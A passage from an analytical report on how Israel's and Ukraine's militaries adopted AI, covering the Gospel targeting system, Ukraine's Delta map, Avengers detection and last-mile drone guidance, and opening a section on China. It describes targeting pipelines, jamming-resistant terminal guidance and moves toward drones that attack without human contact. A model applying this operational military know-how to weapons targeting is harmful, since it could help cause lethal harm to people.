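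Suppose Hamas has buried a rocket launcher under farmland and covered the digging with cloth. Drones, satellites, aircraft and underground seismic sensors record the area, while Unit 8200 intercepts nearby phone traffic. These records arrive in different formats, and most are irrelevant. Machine learning models sort them, convert them into common formats and pick out whatever might matter, such as a vehicle that stopped in the field at night.

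More specialised models then look for particular signs. The IDF trained one to search thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging. Another approach looks for tiny changes across years of images of the same field. A former military leader said these tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Sylvia explains that such a model normally gives a probability, so its output would be something like "buried launcher, 80% likely".

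Gospel combines the results of many such algorithms with other intelligence, such as phone numbers, known contacts and captured documents, and proposes coordinates. It can also propose a house by linking a suspect, perhaps one with a high Lavender score, to a building, for instance through his phone's location or a recorded address. Location data can be too imprecise to identify a building. One of +972 Magazine's sources said the army sometimes struck based on the wide area given by a mobile phone signal, to save the time needed to narrow it down.

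An analyst gets involved after the software proposes a target. She can view the information behind the proposal, look for other evidence and reject it. If she accepts the proposal, a senior officer decides whether the target goes into the target bank. Other software estimates how many civilians are nearby by counting people in drone footage and phones connected to local cell towers. Commanders in the air force, navy and ground forces receive approved targets through an app called Pillar of Fire.

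Analysts' rejections should be useful for training. If the model mistakes a farmer's irrigation trench for a tunnel entrance and an analyst rejects it, the trench can serve as an example of what a tunnel entrance doesn't look like. But the IDF had not kept these rejections, according to an after-action report on the 2021 fighting by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, cited by Brumfiel. The system had therefore been trained on many confirmed targets and very few lookalikes, which tends to make a model identify targets where there are none. The institute's vice-president, Blaise Misztal, hoped that the IDF had since fixed this. Sylvia, writing in 2024, also saw no sign that the IDF was learning from its strikes.

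So the data over Gaza was plentiful but one-sided. Lindsay and Goldfarb's condition is harder to meet than the sheer volume of intercepts suggests.

### What the military has confirmed

The IDF has confirmed the outline of this process. In a post on 2 November 2023, it said that its targeting directorate used Gospel to produce targets quickly, and that the system gave recommendations to a human analyst, who decided whether to pass them on. It claimed "great damage to the enemy" and minimal harm to people not involved. The IDF (2024) later named Gospel again and presented its data tools as a way to make intelligence work more precise and effective. An intelligence official told the Washington Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

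Current and former officers, speaking anonymously, gave the most troubling details. One who had worked in the directorate told +972 Magazine that it was "like a factory", where people worked through a checklist and superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. Others said Gospel recommended attacks on the private homes of suspected militants, including junior ones. In the NZ Herald article, two former leaders described an internal audit that found some Arabic-language tools misinterpreted key slang. Another former official said reports to senior commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. A commander who doubted the Arabic software therefore could not tell from these reports which findings depended on it.

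In both versions, software proposes targets and people approve them. The versions differ on how much the people do, and the official statements do little to settle this because they describe the procedure, not how closely soldiers followed it. The anonymous sources are numerous and fairly consistent across the two investigations, though some may have spoken to both sets of reporters. Brumfiel notes that NPR did not verify the claims in +972 Magazine.

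Sylvia's view shifted as more accounts came out. In his first commentary, RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, he thought it unlikely that even the IDF had a system sophisticated enough to generate targets largely by itself, and wrote that military lawyers had to sign off on every target. By mid-2024 he thought it unlikely that a lawyer had rigorously examined every strike. He still could not verify what Gospel did, but he took the number of strikes as a sign that people were not fully creating, or at least not thoroughly analysing, each target. He concluded that Israel had used AI to expand and speed up targeting rather than refine it.

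### The "first AI war"

Gospel's first major public use was in the fighting in Gaza from 10 to 21 May 2021, which Israel called Operation Guardian of the Walls. The IDF called the operation the first AI war, a phrase The Jerusalem Post used in its headline *Israel's operation against Hamas was the world's first AI war*. Worthy News' *Israel*, which summarizes the newspaper's coverage, names three programs from Unit 8200: Alchemist, Gospel and Depth of Wisdom. An intelligence officer called the new technology "a force multiplier for the entire IDF". The military said AI helped it find rocket launchers, weapons stores and commanders' homes.

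Much less is publicly known about Gospel's two companion systems, Alchemist and Depth of Wisdom. Mimran told AFCEA, an American association for military communications, that Alchemist collects information and that another system, Fire Factory, sorts it into categories. The published accounts name Depth of Wisdom but do not explain what it does.

The IDF struck more than 1,500 targets in the operation, according to *Has Artificial Intelligence Triumphed over Terrorism?* (Antebi, 2022). Sources differ on how many came from AI. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander* reports a speech at a Tel Aviv University conference by Colonel Yoav, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He said that the centre's tools had produced 200 new targets and that his unit had updated the system about 150 times during the fighting. He also described a tool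 that starts with a list of known suspects and finds similar people within seconds, a task that had once taken hundreds of investigators weeks. The Washington Post, citing what seems to be the same talk, says that data science helped the IDF hit 450 targets.

If the figure of 200 is right and the air force attacked all of those targets, roughly 13% of the targets struck in the "AI war" could have been new ones from AI. Many of the others were already in the target bank. The two figures are compatible if the larger one also includes old targets that software helped to update, but nobody has published the breakdown.

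Kochavi made the most famous claim two years later. "In the past, we would produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year," he told Ynetnews, whereas in 2021 the new "machine" had produced 100 in a single day. Other such comparisons are much more modest.

| Source | Before | With AI | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochavi, November 2022, in Lappin | A year's targets | The same number in one or two months | 6 to 12 times |
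| Mimran, December 2023, in Brumfiel | 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, from 20 officers | About 200 in 10 to 12 days | 50 to 120 times |
| Kochavi, June 2023, in Ynetnews | 50 targets a year in Gaza | 100 a day | 730 times |

Kochavi's two statements differ by a factor of at least 60. He may have meant different things, since the earlier one covered several fronts and the later one only Gaza. But his later claim is also hard to reconcile with Yoav's. At 100 new targets a day, the system would have produced about 1,100 in 11 days of fighting, more than five times Yoav's total. The two claims could both be true if the system ran at full speed for only two days.

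The figure of 50 a year is also odd. The air force attacked more than 5,000 targets in 51 days in 2014, before Gospel existed, so analysts must have been able to produce targets much faster, at least in wartime. Kochavi was probably comparing a quiet year with the busiest days of a war.

In the interview, he used "machine" to mean the whole targeting directorate, including its hundreds of soldiers as well as its software, so part of the increase may have come from putting more people on the job. Later accounts leave this out. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield*, for example, gives 100 a day as the output of Gospel itself.

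None of these numbers measures accuracy, because they count proposed targets whether or not the system identified them correctly. They also do not show how many strikes the system led to, although Kochavi added that the IDF attacked half of the daily targets.

Military value is the hardest to judge, and the available evidence isn't encouraging. +972 Magazine's sources said the air force ran out of valuable targets in the 2021 operation too, after ten days, despite the new system. According to Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy*, the IDF believed it had destroyed Hamas's tunnel network from the air in that operation, but by the autumn of 2023 Hamas had repaired the damaged tunnels and was using them again.

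The numbers became much larger in the war that began in October 2023. The IDF announced on 2 November that Gospel had helped it hit 12,000 targets in Gaza. Ynetnews reported at about the same time that the directorate was producing some 150 targets a day, or about 4,000 since the war began. Most of the 12,000 must have come from elsewhere, presumably in large part from the several thousand targets in the bank before the war. The new output did solve the air force's old problem. A senior official in charge of the bank had said earlier in 2023 that, for the first time, the military could generate targets faster than it attacked them.

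### Was targeting first, or only first to be advertised?

Before Israel used machine learning for targeting, it experimented with Arabic and Persian and built a system for predicting rocket fire. Brigadier General Rami Malachi said that the IDF used big data to analyse and forecast launches at Israeli towns during the 2014 war, and that this was its first use of the technology in combat, according to Israel Defense's *IDF to Set Up Big Data Unit* (2017). With such forecasts, the military can warn civilians to take shelter without identifying anyone to attack. In late 2019, however, the IDF's intelligence data analysts identified a planned rocket launch, and the military killed the launch crew before they could fire, according to the IDF's *How do military data analysts assist in thwarting terror activity?* (2021).

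Israel might have used AI in missile defence before intelligence and targeting. In *The AI game changer* (2021), an executive at Rafael, an Israeli arms company, told Ahronheim that two of its products use AI. Iron Dome shoots down rockets, and Windbreaker protects a tank by detecting an incoming shell and destroying it within seconds, too fast for a person to take part. Both entered service years before the targeting directorate opened. But the executive, who traced AI back to the 1950s, counted hand-written rules as AI and did not say whether these systems used such rules or machine learning. If they used machine learning from the start, Israel's military AI began in defensive weapons, which would count against the claim that support uses came first.

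There is some evidence that the IDF used AI for support work, but none of it has an early date. JNS's *Artificial intelligence shaping the IDF in ways never imagined* describes software that takes stock of what the IDF's own units are doing, but the tools already in use at the time were "business intelligence" programs that report what has happened, which need not involve machine learning. Ynetnews' *IDF uses AI in airstrikes, report* says officials confirmed in 2023 that the IDF used AI to choose airstrike targets and to organise the logistics of attacks. The logistics software calculates how much ordnance aircraft need and suggests when to strike, so it is support work of a sort, but its purpose is to carry out a raid that someone has already decided on.

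During the Gaza war the IDF also introduced software that ranks wounded soldiers for evacuation, according to Ynetnews' *IDF expands use of artificial intelligence in Gaza war against Hamas*. That article calls the war the first in which the IDF used AI in combat, though the military had said the same of the 2021 operation two years earlier. In 2025 a former senior officer told The Jerusalem Post that the current war was the world's first AI war, but "first" in these claims is mostly a slogan.

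Israel's earliest known uses of military AI were all in intelligence, so it did not start with support work if intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) counts as non-support. If ISR is excluded from the comparison, the conclusion is the same but less certain. Israel was using AI to nominate targets by May 2021 at the latest, and no known Israeli maintenance, supply or training system that learned from data has an earlier date.

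The weakness of this second result is that Israel had strong reason to publicise its use of AI for targeting, which might frighten its enemies and attract buyers for its technology, and little reason to publicise AI for maintenance. *Israel – Hamas 2024 Symposium – Beyond The Headlines* (2024) reports that officials have acknowledged using AI for targeting support, intelligence analysis, forecasting and command, but it does not list maintenance. But Ahronheim writes that the IDF has been working on AI "for decades", so a repair-scheduling tool from 2016 could easily have gone unnoticed, and finding one such tool with a date would reverse the result.

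Israel also tests the more careful version of the claim, which is that militaries at peace start with support but war can change the order. The IDF created its targeting directorate in 2019, between major campaigns. If that period counts as peacetime, Israel is a clear exception. But Kochavi told Ynetnews that Israel's Supreme Court had ruled, during the Palestinian uprising of the early 2000s, that the country was in a continuing armed conflict and not a policing operation. By that definition, Israel has hardly been at peace since, so it is not an exception. But defending the claim this way means it no longer covers a state that is always preparing for the next round of fighting.

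### Language models, cloud computing and Iran

Since 2023 Israel has extended its use of AI from target lists to plain-language queries and the command of forces. According to IEMed (2025), Unit 8200 has built a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, and appears to have trained it on Palestinians' intercepted conversations in Arabic. Analysts can ask it about a particular person instead of searching the records themselves. Training on real conversations may make it better than the old tools at understanding coded language, such as talk of watermelons, but no test has been published. The conversations also come from people Israel chose to listen to, which could bias the model's answers in ways that are hard for analysts to notice.

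Much of the computing power came from American companies. An Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the 7 October attack. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers doubled by July 2024, to more than 13.6 petabytes. Microsoft later withdrew some of its services. The usage figures don't show what the military used the models for. Some of it may have been the translation and paperwork covered by the support-first claim, but that use would have come years after Gospel.

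Small Israeli firms gained from the war as well. Between October 2023 and December 2024, the defence ministry gave start-ups and other small companies 101 contracts worth a total of about $219 million, according to CSIS. Many of their founders had learned their skills in the IDF.

Israel then began to centralize this work. On 1 January 2025, the Ministry of Defense announced an AI and Autonomy Administration to lead research and development for every branch of the military (*Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration*, 2025). The IDF has also launched an AI division within its directorate for communications and cyber defence, to bring together many of the projects that separate units had started. Egozi's *New AI Division In IDF* presents the division as a response to the fighting in Gaza and with Iran. Israel created a central body for military AI about five years after its targeting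 directorate, while the Pentagon created the JAIC 14 months after Maven.

In the 2026 war with Iran, Israeli officers emphasised battle management more than target lists. Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the IDF's software development unit, Matzpen, said that everyone from headquarters to a pilot or a soldier at the front now had "the same system with the same data", as Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives* reports. A shared map of this kind can work with very little AI, so his account leaves it unclear how much of the system is really AI, the same question Jack Shanahan raised about Maven.

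Matzpen's other project is an "operational information factory" that gathers military information and answers commanders' questions about it. Bashi, who runs the unit that built it, was delighted with the results. "I don't understand how the system connected it all," he said in OODA Loop's *ChatIDF*. The commanders who rely on its answers will usually know less about the system than he does.

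## How did Ukraine's military come to AI through battlefield software?

Delta, the digital map Ukrainian forces use to share information about the enemy, ran for about eight years before its developers added machine learning. While the American and Israeli programmes began with more video and intercepts than analysts could review, Ukraine's began with volunteer programmers who wrote software for soldiers who wanted to know where the enemy was. That software later carried much of the data that Ukraine's AI needed.

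### A map without AI

Between 2014, when Russia first occupied Ukrainian territory, and the full-scale invasion of February 2022, volunteers from the technology industry gave the army 11 systems for following the battlefield and directing fire. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, these systems used modern data-handling methods but no machine learning.

One volunteer group, Aerorozvidka ("aerial reconnaissance"), built drones and the Delta software. Delta began as a map that showed soldiers in the Donbas region where enemy troops and equipment were. Chat, video and mission planning came later. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* compares this expansion to Amazon's, which sold only books before adding other products. CJADC2 is the Pentagon's acronym for a planned network linking all its forces and allies.

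Sources disagree by a year about when work on Delta began. CEPA, a Washington think tank, credits Aerorozvidka with an "early Delta system" in 2015. CSIS gives 2016, as does NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Battlefield Innovation* (2024), which reports on a visit by three members of the Ukrainian defence ministry's Delta team. The ministry's announcements of Delta's adoption don't say when work started. The 2016 date has better support, and the 2015 date may refer to a prototype.

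The later steps are easier to date because the government announced each decision.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 4 February 2023 | The cabinet introduces Delta in the defence forces and allows hosting on servers abroad |
| August 2024 | The supreme commander's headquarters extends Delta to the whole security and defence sector, including the National Guard, border guards and police |
| 6 August 2025 | The defence minister orders its use at every level of command |

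Interfax-Ukraine's *Govt of Ukraine decides to introduce Delta system in Defense Forces* and Tyshchenko's (2023) *Ukraine's Defence Forces to introduce Delta system which gives advantage over occupiers* give the first date. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Deploys Delta Situational Awareness System Across All Defense Units* reports the second decision, and dev.ua's *Over 130,000 enemy targets hit* dates the third. According to CSIS, Aerorozvidka handed Delta over to the ministry's innovation centre in 2023. The handover may have been under way earlier, since the ministry already described Delta as its centre's creation that February.

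Each decision covered more people or gave existing use a firmer basis. The 2024 extension followed a security audit, according to 112.ua's *Delta System Will Be Used by the Entire Security and Defense Sector*. But the decisions don't show when soldiers began relying on Delta. In *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence credits the system with a part in the defence of Kyiv in early 2022, a year before the cabinet acted. The August 2025 order, which the ministry says provided a legal framework for wide use, came in the fourth year of the full-scale war.

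Even that order did not complete the process. Rozouvan could not establish when integration would be complete (*Ukraine's Delta system to become ‘only source for data transfers' across AFU*), and Euromaidan Press found no published timeline (*Ukraine’s AI war room just got real*). The number of users still grew quickly. The ministry had hoped for 100,000 by the end of 2024, according to UNN's *The Defense Ministry wants to increase the number of Delta platform users*, and a December 2025 Interfax-Ukraine headline put the total above 200,000.

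### Resistance before the invasion

The military leadership was slower than its soldiers to accept the volunteers' work. According to a 2022 press report reposted on the investors' forum Belegger.nl, the then defence minister disbanded Aerorozvidka's military unit in 2019. The unit was hastily revived in October 2021 as a Russian invasion loomed.

Delta also had a competitor, Dzvin, which the armed forces formally introduced in 2022. CSIS blames bureaucracy and corruption for Dzvin's failure to attract users. Several military officials told its researchers that Delta had become the standard and that Dzvin no longer mattered.

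This evidence shows neglect and rivalry more clearly than outright hostility to the software. Militarnyi notes that Delta has been tested at NATO exercises since 2019, the year the minister disbanded the unit, so it must have had some support among officials. The threat of war was enough to change minds about Aerorozvidka, and the unit was revived about four months before the full-scale invasion. However, the cabinet didn't adopt the unit's map until a year after the invasion.

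The invasion also sped up the programming. Delta's developers issued more than 30 releases in 2022, adding over 40 features, many in response to requests from the front. For example, drone crews were jamming one another and competing for radio frequencies, so the developers built a shared flight timetable that looks like a spreadsheet. By late 2024, crews were using it to plan about 106,000 missions a month.

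### Artillery apps that spread from unit to unit

Kropyva, an artillery app that the volunteer organisation Army SOS developed in 2014, was probably the most widely adopted of the early volunteer systems, which also included Delta. A soldier enters the enemy's coordinates on a tablet, and the app sends them to the nearest available battery with the aiming calculations already done. CSIS reports that 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian artillery units use Kropyva for fire control, and that it cuts the time between receiving an order and striking by up to a factor of ten.

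GIS Arta, another system for coordinating artillery, became better known abroad because Western newspapers called it "Uber for artillery". Ukrainian officials told CSIS that Kropyva was more widely used and had more effect.

Neither app needed machine learning to do this. Physics equations give a shell's path, and comparing distances identifies the nearest free gun. If such software counted as AI, Ukraine's military use of AI would have begun with battle management in 2014. Under the narrower definition used here, the apps are background. They got soldiers used to entering targets into a shared system and acting on its output.

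They have also remained in use as Delta has spread. Kropyva and Delta can both work without an internet connection, according to CEPA, and they share data without being fully integrated. Officials nonetheless describe Delta as a single network. *Дроны, "Дельта" и другие* (Легалов and Барышников, 2026), a Russian-language report, quotes the US Army secretary, Daniel Driscoll, telling a Senate committee in May 2026 that Delta "fully integrates" every drone, sensor and weapon. Ukraine may want such a network, but people who have worked with Delta describe less complete integration.

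### From roadside cameras to drone video

The first known use of machine learning in this account came soon after the invasion and was not part of Delta. Russian columns were driving across northern Ukraine, and the armed forces needed to know what was in them and where they were going. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes how volunteers collected footage from fixed cameras along major roads, labelled the vehicles by hand and trained models to recognise them. The camera data gave the vehicles' locations. The volunteers later became the defence ministry's Avengers team, whose detection software is also called Avengers.

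After the Russians withdrew from the north, the models lost most of their value because few enemy vehicles were left on the roads. The fighting moved to fields and tree lines, where the footage came from drones. A tank that fills half the picture from a roadside camera may be a smudge partly covered by a bush when a drone films it from high above. There was also far more video to review.

The team responded by working on the data before the models. It wrote common rules for labelling, and volunteers and companies helped apply them, which produced one large military dataset. It also set aside a collection of difficult pictures for testing. For a model meant to find a certain Russian tank, the test pictures show that tank in different colours, under camouflage or beneath an anti-drone net. Because the model has never seen these pictures, its score shows whether it has learned to recognise the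 tank or just memorised the examples.

The team found that several small models, each trained for one kind of footage, were more accurate than one large model. Approved drone companies can also train their own software on selected parts of the dataset in a protected environment, without removing the data.

This arrangement is more careful than Israel's in 2021, when the IDF was not keeping its analysts' rejections for training. Ukraine's published accounts do not cover what happens to every false alarm. But the ministry reported in October 2025 that updates had greatly reduced false detections and repeated alerts about stationary objects, so someone was presumably tracking these errors.

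In 2024 the ministry's centre began adding machine-learning models to Delta itself to search video and text for enemy forces. That year it also connected Delta to Vezha ("tower"), a video platform that a battalion of the Territorial Defence Forces had written for its own use. In September the ministry reported that Avengers was detecting about 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. In August 2025 Euromaidan Press described AI as a recent addition to Delta, but automatic detection had by then been working for at least 11 months.

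Even so, people seem to have supplied most of what was on Delta's map in late 2024, with AI playing a smaller role. According to CSIS, military personnel were then entering more than 600,000 enemy objects a month. At 12,000 detections a week, Avengers was making roughly 52,000 a month, or one for every 11 or 12 human entries. The comparison is rough because the same vehicle can appear many times in either count.

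AI also added information from sound and text to the map. Zvook is a network of microphones, at about $500 a station, that listens for drones and cruise missiles flying too low for radar. Its models distinguish their engine noise from the sounds of cars and birds, and a detection usually appears in Delta within 12 seconds. CSIS reports a false alarm rate of 1.6 per cent. To hide its radars from Russian attack, Ukraine now keeps many of them switched off until Zvook detects something.

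Griselda, a commercial system, is another intelligence tool. It processes intercepted Russian conversations and the thousands of messages that soldiers post in group chats, transcribing speech, picking out names and places, and putting the results on the map. Its founder, who has an interest in selling it, estimates that it removes 99 per cent of the human labour. The estimate doesn't cover how many mistakes the people doing the remaining 1 per cent must catch.

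### From a video alert to a strike

James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter pilot who spent six months with the American military's assistance group for Ukraine, described the current process for the Modern War Institute in 2026. In his example, an operator has 30 live drone feeds, chosen by unit and area, open in Vezha. Avengers searches the connected video in the background. When it detects a probable vehicle, an alert flashes beside the feed showing it.

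The operator classifies the object in the picture only as precisely as the evidence allows. She might label a blurred shape under a tree "howitzer", "car" or "unknown". She then publishes the object to a layer of the Delta map, with its coordinates, the time, an image and the name or handle of whoever reported it. Crews and commanders with access to that layer see it at once.

The commander responsible for that area usually has authority to attack without asking a distant headquarters. He can look for a drone or gun within range while an analyst is still refining the identification. The strike crew can message the person who found the vehicle to ask whether it has moved. Another Delta module, Target Hub, lets units assign the strike on the map.

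Afterwards the unit reports the result, and programs linked to Delta check whether the target was damaged or destroyed. Verified hits also earn units points under a reward scheme. This verification is the newest step in the cycle. In late 2024 the developers were still writing software to cover the whole cycle, and a year later the ministry was publishing totals of verified hits.

Andreasen contrasts this with the American process, in which a report goes up through an intelligence section and a headquarters and then back down to a weapon, often with a soldier retyping coordinates between systems. He attributes much of Ukraine's speed to shared records and delegated authority. He wants the US Army to license Delta, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his point about delegation suggests that buying the software wouldn't be enough.

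Intelligence gathering is hard to separate from attack in this sequence, because an attack may follow an alert within minutes. The software has also moved closer to proposing targets. In a command post on the eastern front, Méheut and Konovalova watched coloured frames appear on live video (*Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, 2026). Green frames marked Russian equipment, blue marked Ukrainian forces, and orange was used when the two were hard to tell apart. A red frame marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line, and a duty officer logged his coordinates.

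Andreasen describes Avengers as searching mainly for vehicles and equipment. But a system that marks one running man for soldiers whose job is to find targets comes very close to target nomination.

### What the official figures count

Ukraine publishes more numbers about Delta than Israel does about Gospel. In August 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said that Delta "supports targeting more than 2,000 enemy assets daily", and that this came to over half a million verified targets in a year. Two months later, the ministry's *Order on implementing DELTA provides Defence Forces with a legal framework* reported that more than 130,000 targets had been destroyed or damaged since the order, a quarter of them soldiers.

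The figures don't quite match. At 2,000 targets a day, the total for a year would be 730,000, but half a million verified hits is about 1,400 a day. Either around a third of the targets had no verified hit, or the pace rose during the year. The later figure gives some support to the second explanation, because 130,000 verified hits in the nine weeks from 6 August to 8 October is about 2,100 a day.

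News reports have blurred the distinctions further. Rozouvan writes that Delta helps *destroy* 2,000 targets a day, a stronger claim than the one in the ministry's English text. Kohanets, in *AI-Powered Battle Network*, gives 130,000 as the total since Delta's launch, but the ministry's figure covered only two months.

Delta is also said to have cut the time from detection to strike from 72 hours to a few minutes, but neither of the ministry's two announcements includes this claim. Without a source, readers cannot tell whether 72 hours was an average or a bad case, or which weapons the comparison covers. The process Andreasen describes could certainly take minutes, but that doesn't establish how long it took before Delta.

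The larger problem is that these Delta totals do not separate strikes that began with an AI alert from those that began with a soldier looking at a screen. They also do not show how many of the same targets Ukraine would have hit without Delta. Units also report their hits through Delta, so the total can rise when more units report, even if the fighting stays the same. The number of units using Delta rose by nearly 10 per cent in those two months.

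The ministry says the AI alone is about 70 per cent accurate "in identifying unique pieces of equipment" and has an average detection time of 2.2 seconds. The accuracy figure could mean that the software finds 70 of every 100 Russian vehicles in view, or that 70 of every 100 alerts it raises are correct and the other 30 point to tractors, wrecks or friendly vehicles. Andreasen and Kohanets both read it the first way. If they are right, the ministry has not published the false alarm rate, which is the figure a reviewer most needs.

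When the ministry published these results, the software could not detect equipment at night. Accounts also conflict on how well it handles decoys. One CSIS paper reports that Avengers can distinguish them from real targets, while another from the same series lists them among the main obstacles to automatic target recognition, for both software and people. Most plausibly, Avengers recognises the decoys in its training data but not new ones that the Russians make.

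Exercises have produced more dramatic results. Ten Ukrainian drone specialists brought Delta to a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, and their side eliminated two battalions in a day, according to press accounts that CEPA cites. Kreps's warning about exercises applies here too. The specialists also had several years' experience fighting with drones, and nobody reran the exercise without the AI.

### Guidance for the last stretch of flight

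Machine learning came to Ukraine's weapons through a different problem, the unreliable radio links between drones and their pilots. First-person-view (FPV) drones are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera, usually into the target. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block radio signals within 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot tends to lose the picture as the drone nears its target. Hills can also cut the link, and a signal delay of two or three seconds makes a moving lorry very difficult to hit.

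With last-mile guidance, a computer on the drone flies the final approach. CSIS watched a demonstration by The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company whose module costs between $50 and $100. The pilot flies the drone to the area and finds a lorry. When she flips a switch, a red square appears round the lorry and the software takes over. One algorithm tracks the lorry from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network updates the lorry's outline as it moves. Because all the computing happens on board, jamming the radio link no longer stops the attack.

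According to CSIS, AI guidance raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, and a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures are consistent, since at a success rate of 10–20 per cent a hit takes five to ten attempts on average. Training time can also fall to as little as half an hour.

Yet Andreasen found that experienced Ukrainian pilots often choose to fly the last stretch by hand, because they get more kills that way. They can aim at a weak point, or notice that the software has locked on to the wrong feature. The two accounts may differ because they define success differently. Drone operators interviewed by CSIS spoke of a "reasonable impact radius", meaning that the drone will probably hit the tank, but perhaps not in a spot where the hit would destroy it. Much of the evidence also comes from conversations with manufacturers.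 The guidance probably helps a novice, or anyone whose link is failing, much more than an expert with a clear picture.

AI was also still rare on Ukraine's drones when CSIS studied it. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, equal to about half of one per cent of the roughly two million drones its industry built that year, although volunteers and units also bought and fitted equipment themselves.

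### How much autonomy was in use

CSIS concluded from evidence through the end of 2024 that full autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. AI did particular jobs, such as recognising a vehicle or holding a course, and people decided what to attack. Ukrainian sources often call any uncrewed vehicle "autonomous", which makes the technology sound more advanced than it was.

In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones, and no infantry. It was the first operation of its kind. The attack shows the difference between uncrewed and autonomous weapons, because people were steering all of the machines from a distance.

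The long-range drones that strike Russian oil refineries are a less clear-cut case. They find their way without satellite navigation by comparing the ground below with stored images. A route may have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences. The best known, the Lyutyi, still relied mainly on a human operator for its final approach.

Drones with last-mile guidance also fall outside the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, because the pilot selects the target. But the pilot may lose contact with the drone after it locks on, and then nobody can call off the attack if the target turns out to be an ambulance.

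Some companies want to give drones more autonomy. ZIR System makes a module the size of a bar of soap that detects vehicles and infantry and locks on to them from a kilometre away. The company is working towards a drone that would search an assigned zone and attack what it found without any communication. Such a drone would meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon if it chose its own target after launch.

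By 2026 the position had shifted a little. Andreasen writes that most autonomy in Ukraine is still "narrow and task-specific" and that systems which search, select and attack by themselves "remain uncommon", which allows for a few where CSIS had said "not yet present". The amount of AI used around the human decision has clearly grown. A drone's display may now box possible targets, Avengers checks many feeds at once, and guidance software can finish the attack. A crew may use one of these without the others.

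### Paperwork and supply came later

One of CSIS's main findings is that military AI in Ukraine is "overwhelmingly geared toward supportive functions", meaning that it informs and assists people instead of replacing them. These functions include finding a tank for a drone crew to attack, which is combat work by any ordinary standard, so the finding is not clear evidence for the support-first claim.

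The same study lists six uses of AI that expanded after the invasion: autonomy, open-source intelligence, command and control, demining, training, and damage assessment. Only training is clearly support work as the term is used here, and the list does not include maintenance, supply or administration. The study gives no date for the first AI simulator.

In Andreasen's account of 2026, soldiers translate documents, edit reports and prepare briefings with the same general AI tools that civilians use. He regards these office uses as the broadest layer of AI in the Ukrainian forces. In late 2024 the ministry's developers were still working on a Ukrainian-language chatbot to help Delta's users with technical problems. The earliest dated evidence for office AI therefore comes some years after the roadside cameras. Soldiers could have started using public chatbots much earlier without telling anyone,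 which would be what Kreps describes as "shadow" adoption.

The army's administrative software lagged behind its battlefield software. Interfax-Ukraine reported in a December 2025 headline that the whole army would use SAP, the software companies use to manage stock and accounts, and two other digital systems by the end of 2026. By the time of that report, Ukrainian gunners had been sending target coordinates through Kropyva for about a decade.

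Machines now do more of the carrying in field supply. Since the autumn of 2025, units have been able to use Delta to record supply missions by ground robots. A 2026 headline on the news page *Fighting system DELTA* gives a figure of 112,000 logistics and evacuation missions by uncrewed vehicles since the start of the year. But a robot that carries ammunition under remote control need not use any machine learning.

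### What Ukraine does to the support-first claim

Ukraine's first known military AI identified Russian vehicles on the roads in 2022. If such intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) counts as non-support work, Ukraine did not start with support. The conclusion is the same if ISR is excluded, but somewhat less certain. The military was buying AI-guided drones in 2024, and there is no equally early date for AI in its offices, workshops or supply chain. However, an undated training simulator or a few unrecorded chatbots could have come before the drones.

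Ukraine's case contradicts the strongest version of the claim, that every military first uses AI in support roles. The American case contradicts it only if intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) does not count as support, and Israel may have had an earlier repair tool that remains secret. Ukraine is a better counterexample because outside researchers examined what its military had before. CSIS found that Kyiv had not made AI a priority in its defence strategy until 2022, and that neither the volunteers' software nor the drones in use had machine learning. There was little earlier AI of any kind, so an overlooked support programme is less likely.

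Ukraine's experience is consistent with the more careful version of the argument, which allows war to change the usual order. The war shaped what came first. The invasion sent Russian columns past roadside cameras, which gave programmers an urgent reason to analyse the footage, and later Russian jamming created demand for guidance that could work without a radio link. Companies told CSIS that the Russians had once needed a month or more to adapt to a Ukrainian innovation, but later sometimes needed only two or three days. Under that pressure, software that finds seven in ten vehicles by day and none at night can still be worth using.

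But the careful version also predicts that a military at peace will begin with support, and Ukraine's history can't be used to test that. Delta's whole history is a wartime one if the war began in 2014, and if it began in February 2022, the army had no significant AI programme before then, in its depots or anywhere else. The weakest version is that some militaries choose to begin with support, and Ukraine is not one of them.

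## Does China's military start with logistics?

China may show what a military uses AI for first in peacetime. Ukraine could not, because it was at war before it began using military AI. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have not fought a war in more than four decades. They also have a central logistics organisation, the Joint Logistics Support Force (JLSF), which is at the centre of plans for an AI-assisted supply system. If militaries at peace start by using AI for support work, China should follow that pattern.

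The evidence on China is thinner than for the other three countries. There are no known Chinese figures like the Pentagon's counts of Maven users, and no known start date like December 2017, when Maven's algorithms reached analysts. Outsiders rely on Chinese military doctrine, reports in state newspapers and thousands of procurement notices.

### What intelligentization asks for

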